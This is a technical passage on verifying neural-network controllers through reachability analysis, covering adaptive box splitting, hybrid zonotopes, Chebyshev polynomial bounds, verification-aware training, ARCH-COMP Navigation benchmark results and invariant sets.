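Harapanahalli and colleagues' program chooses where and when to split boxes during the analysis. At each control step, it follows a box for a small part of the step, measures how fast the box grows and predicts its width at the end of the step. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, the program goes back to the start of the step and halves the box along every axis, which gives 2^n smaller boxes for n states. Two other limits set how many times it can split a box and how many times it can recompute the network bounds for the smaller boxes. Bounding the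 network usually takes the most time, so using one set of network bounds for several boxes can make the analysis faster.

On a plant with a position and a velocity, this method produced a final area of 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds, compared with 0.010 in 3.1 seconds for Reach-LP with 16 equal pieces. The gain was smaller on a nonlinear vehicle with four states. The final volume was 0.787 after 3.3 seconds, compared with 0.803 after 4.3 seconds for equal splitting. Bounding the network separately for smaller boxes made a larger difference. With the same limit on splitting, doing this at one more level reduced the vehicle's final volume from 1.69 to 0.787 and about doubled the computing time.

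The method allows for disturbances, but these experiments include none. In the error bound described earlier, smaller boxes reduce the terms for the initial width and the network error but not the disturbance term. Splitting during the run, unlike splitting only the initial set, can divide the spread caused by earlier disturbances, but the full disturbance still applies to every new box at the next step.

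A program could also split the range of the disturbance. Halving it at every step doubles the number of cases each time, so there are 2^k cases after k steps, or about a million after 20 steps and 10^15 after 50. If the disturbance acts on four states separately and the program halves all four ranges, there are 16^k cases.

Splitting the disturbance set into cases helps little if the disturbance is added to the state, because the Minkowski sum is already exact. The only benefit is that the network receives smaller sets at later steps, and merging the cases to limit their number removes that benefit.

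A fixed grid avoids the exponential growth over time. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) covers the reachable set with rectangular cells, computes where the system can go from each cell over several steps, and covers the resulting set with cells again. Many disturbance sequences lead to the same cell, so the number of cells depends on the size of the region they cover rather than on the horizon.

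Covering a set with cells adds less than one cell width on each side. In the single-state loop with a = 0.9 and a disturbance bound of 0.01, cells of width 0.001 would raise the final radius from 0.1 to at most 0.11. But the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of states. With 100 cells along each axis, a plant with two states needs up to 10,000 cells, and one with 12 states needs up to 10^24.

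### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes can remove the relaxation error of a ReLU network completely. A hybrid zonotope contains the points

c + a1·g1 + … + ap·gp + b1·h1 + … + bq·hq,

where each ai lies between −1 and 1 and each bj is either −1 or 1. The factors may also have to satisfy a list of linear equations. For example, 0.5·a + 2·b describes two separate intervals, from −2.5 to −1.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. An ordinary zonotope would have to include the gap between them.

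The graph of an uncertain ReLU neuron has two straight pieces, and one binary factor b selects between them. Neurons that are always on or always off need no binary factor. With q binary factors, the set has up to 2^q convex pieces.

The number of binary factors therefore depends on how many neurons are uncertain, which depends on the size of the set. In the earlier layer of 20 neurons, 2 were uncertain at an input radius of 0.1 and all 20 at a radius of 1.6. Over ten steps, the smaller radius would give 20 binary factors and up to about a million pieces, while the larger would give 200 factors and up to about 10^60 pieces. The program can store the set without listing the pieces, but to check whether the set contains an unsafe state, it has to solve a mixed-integer problem, which can take exponential time.

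A disturbance represented by an ordinary zonotope adds only continuous factors. It can still increase the number of binary factors later, because a wider set makes more neurons uncertain.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* applies hybrid zonotopes to recurrent networks, which keep hidden values from one step to the next, so their output depends on earlier inputs too. Unrolling such a network over time produces a very large network without memory. The method avoids unrolling by building sets that pair each starting state with the state it leads to after t steps, and it passes the hidden values on with their dependencies intact. For ReLU networks, the computed reachable set is exact. The same pairs give the backward reachable set, which contains the starting states that lead to a given target.

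The method ranks the uncertain neurons in all layers by the area of their triangles to decide which exact graphs to replace with triangles. For an input range from l to u, the triangle's area is −l·u/2. This is 0.5 for the range from −1 to 1 and 0.095 for the range from −0.1 to 1.9, so the second neuron would be the better one to relax. Lowering the limit on the number of binary factors makes the computation easier but the enclosure looser.

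In this work, a recurrent network also represents the plant, so the computed sets are exact for that network but not necessarily for the real plant. Covering the real plant would require bounding the model's error and adding it at each step like a disturbance, and the published method does neither.

### Chebyshev polynomials in place of Taylor expansions

For smooth functions on wide sets, Chebyshev polynomials can remove much of the approximation error, as in the example 1/(1 + 25x²). Xie and Alanwar tested the two kinds of polynomial in otherwise identical programs, so any difference in the results comes from the polynomials.

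They give a formula for the widest set that a Taylor expansion can cover. If d is the distance from the centre of the set to the nearest complex number where the function becomes infinite, a polynomial of degree N stays within an error tolerance tol up to a half-width of roughly

d·tol^(1/N).

For the sigmoid with temperature 0.1 and a set centred on the switching point, d is 0.31. With a tolerance of 0.001, the half-width limit is about 0.06 at degree 4, 0.16 at degree 10 and 0.25 at degree 32. Xie and Alanwar measured limits slightly higher than predicted, but within 2% by degree 32. The Chebyshev polynomials exceeded the Taylor limit at about degree 20. The degree they need rises in proportion to the set's width.

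In closed loops, the Chebyshev version completed some runs in which the Taylor version diverged, and it changed some verdicts from unknown to proven. On the Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators, which contain only polynomials, the two versions computed bit-for-bit identical sets in all 280 pairs of runs. For smooth functions that stay finite even at complex numbers, the improvement is at most a constant factor.

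Better polynomials don't remove the wrapping effect either. Xie and Alanwar found that at high degrees, the boxes in their set representation, rather than the dynamics, limited further improvement. Their experiments include no disturbance, so they don't show how much sooner the Taylor version would diverge if a disturbance widened the sets.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Some networks produce much looser enclosures than others that control the plant almost equally well. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, use this during training. After each update of the network, their program computes a box around the reachable states at every step with CROWN, a fast method that bounds a network with linear functions. The training objective rewards the network for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles, and penalises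 the total volume of the boxes:

sum over all steps of (width along axis 1) · (width along axis 2) · …

The program can compute how each network weight affects these widths, so training can reduce them directly.

Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for the same vehicle, one with a weight of 4 on this penalty and the other with a weight of 0.05. Simulated runs looked almost the same for both, but the first controller's boxes were much smaller. Since the true reachable sets were nearly identical, its boxes must be smaller mostly because they overestimate those sets by less.

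A simpler controller did not do better in another task. It was a linear function plus a constant, so it had no neurons to relax. Its simulated runs avoided the obstacles, but its boxes did not. A network with three hidden layers, trained for the same task, reached the goal in 24 steps with boxes that avoided every obstacle.

The penalty encourages small boxes but doesn't guarantee a proof, so the finished network still has to pass a separate check. Training also takes longer because the program repeatedly computes the reachable sets. The vehicle's network needed 20,000 training rounds. But a fast verifier may be enough after training, which would allow checks while the vehicle is running.

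ARCH-COMP's Navigation benchmark allows a comparison across several tools. A robot starts near position (3, 3) and has to avoid a square obstacle and reach a goal region around the origin after 6 seconds, or 30 control steps. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the network from individual states, and the other was trained using whole sets of states. Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results.

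| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proof in 412 s, with repeated splitting | proof in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proof in 135 s, 640 pieces | proof in 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | proof in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | proof in 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the set-trained controller. The three tools with a listed proof for only one controller, or with different numbers of pieces for the two, all did better on the set-trained one, although they represent sets differently. The improvement is therefore unlikely to depend on one tool's method.

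These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from a tighter outer estimate and how much from a smaller true reachable set. The set-trained controller may shrink the true set by bringing neighbouring runs together faster. An inner estimate for each controller could separate the two effects. The benchmark also contains no disturbance and only one pair of controllers, so the factor of 180 may not carry over to other loops.

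### Proofs for all later times

The remedies above still produce a proof for a fixed number of steps. An invariant set can extend the proof to any horizon. A set S is invariant if

f(x, N(x), w) lies in S for every x in S and every w in W.

Once the state is in S, no allowed disturbance can push it out. If S contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the loop is safe for all time, and the program only has to check one step. Control designers can also build such a set from a function V that decreases along the loop, as described earlier.

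A step-by-step analysis sometimes finds an invariant set on its own. E(k+1) contains every state the loop can reach from E(k) in one step, so if E(k+1) lies inside E(k), E(k) is invariant. Chaudhury and colleagues encourage this in training by penalising changes between successive boxes after step 22. In one experiment, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. That box was 5.5 units long and 1.0 wide and contained neither of the two obstacles, so the vehicle can never hit them after step 22. But the goal region was only 1 unit long, so the result does not prove that the vehicle stays at the goal.

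This set is invariant without disturbance, and it might remain invariant under a small one. If the next box lies inside the current box with a margin of at least w̄ on every side, adding a disturbance of up to w̄ to each state cannot push the loop out of the current box.

In an unrolled analysis, the program may compute both E(22) and E(23) directly from the initial set. Finding E(23) inside E(22) then proves nothing about later steps, because E(22) may contain unreachable states and E(23) does not have to cover the states that follow from them. To apply the test, the program has to start a new calculation from E(22).

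A verifier can jump several steps at once to show that the state stays bounded for all time. In the rotating loop, no axis-aligned square is invariant, because one step always rotates its corners outside. But with a disturbance bound of 0.01, a square of radius 0.12 grows to a radius of 0.163 after one step and shrinks to 0.1199 after two, so a state that starts in the square stays within 0.163 on each axis for all time. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* also repeats jumps of several steps until the set becomes invariant or the program reaches a maximum number of steps.

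An invariant set helps only once the reachable set lies inside it. In CartPole, an invariant set inside the small target region would cover the last two seconds and all later times, but the program would still have to compute an accurate enclosure for the first eight seconds.

If the disturbance is too large, no suitable invariant set exists. The earlier plant with a limited actuator, x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + u(k) + w(k) with u = −0.2x limited to 0.1 in size, illustrates this. An interval from −r to r is invariant if r lies in the following range.

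| Disturbance bound | Smallest r | Largest r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.06 | none | none |

An interval that holds the state must be wide enough to contain the spread from the disturbance and narrow enough for the actuator to bring the state back. The smallest and largest such intervals coincide at a disturbance bound of 0.05. Above that bound, as shown earlier, the loop cannot keep the state within any interval, so a tighter enclosure would not help.

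A different controller might keep the state in a set that it can leave under the network's control. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) studies control invariance, a weaker property that requires only that some permitted control input keeps the next state in the set. In the example with a disturbance bound of 0.06, the interval from −0.4 to 0.4 has this property because, at a state of 0.4, the full control input of −0.1 keeps the next state at or below 0.4. The network applies only −0.08 there, so the next state can reach 0.42.

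An analysis can also miss an invariant set that exists. In the earlier loop x(k+1) = 0.8x − 0.5x·|x| + w(k), with a disturbance bound of 0.021, the interval from −0.086 to 0.086 is invariant, up to rounding. A program that bounds only the size of the quadratic term never finds this interval, because its computed sets grow at every step. It would find the interval if it also kept the term's sign.
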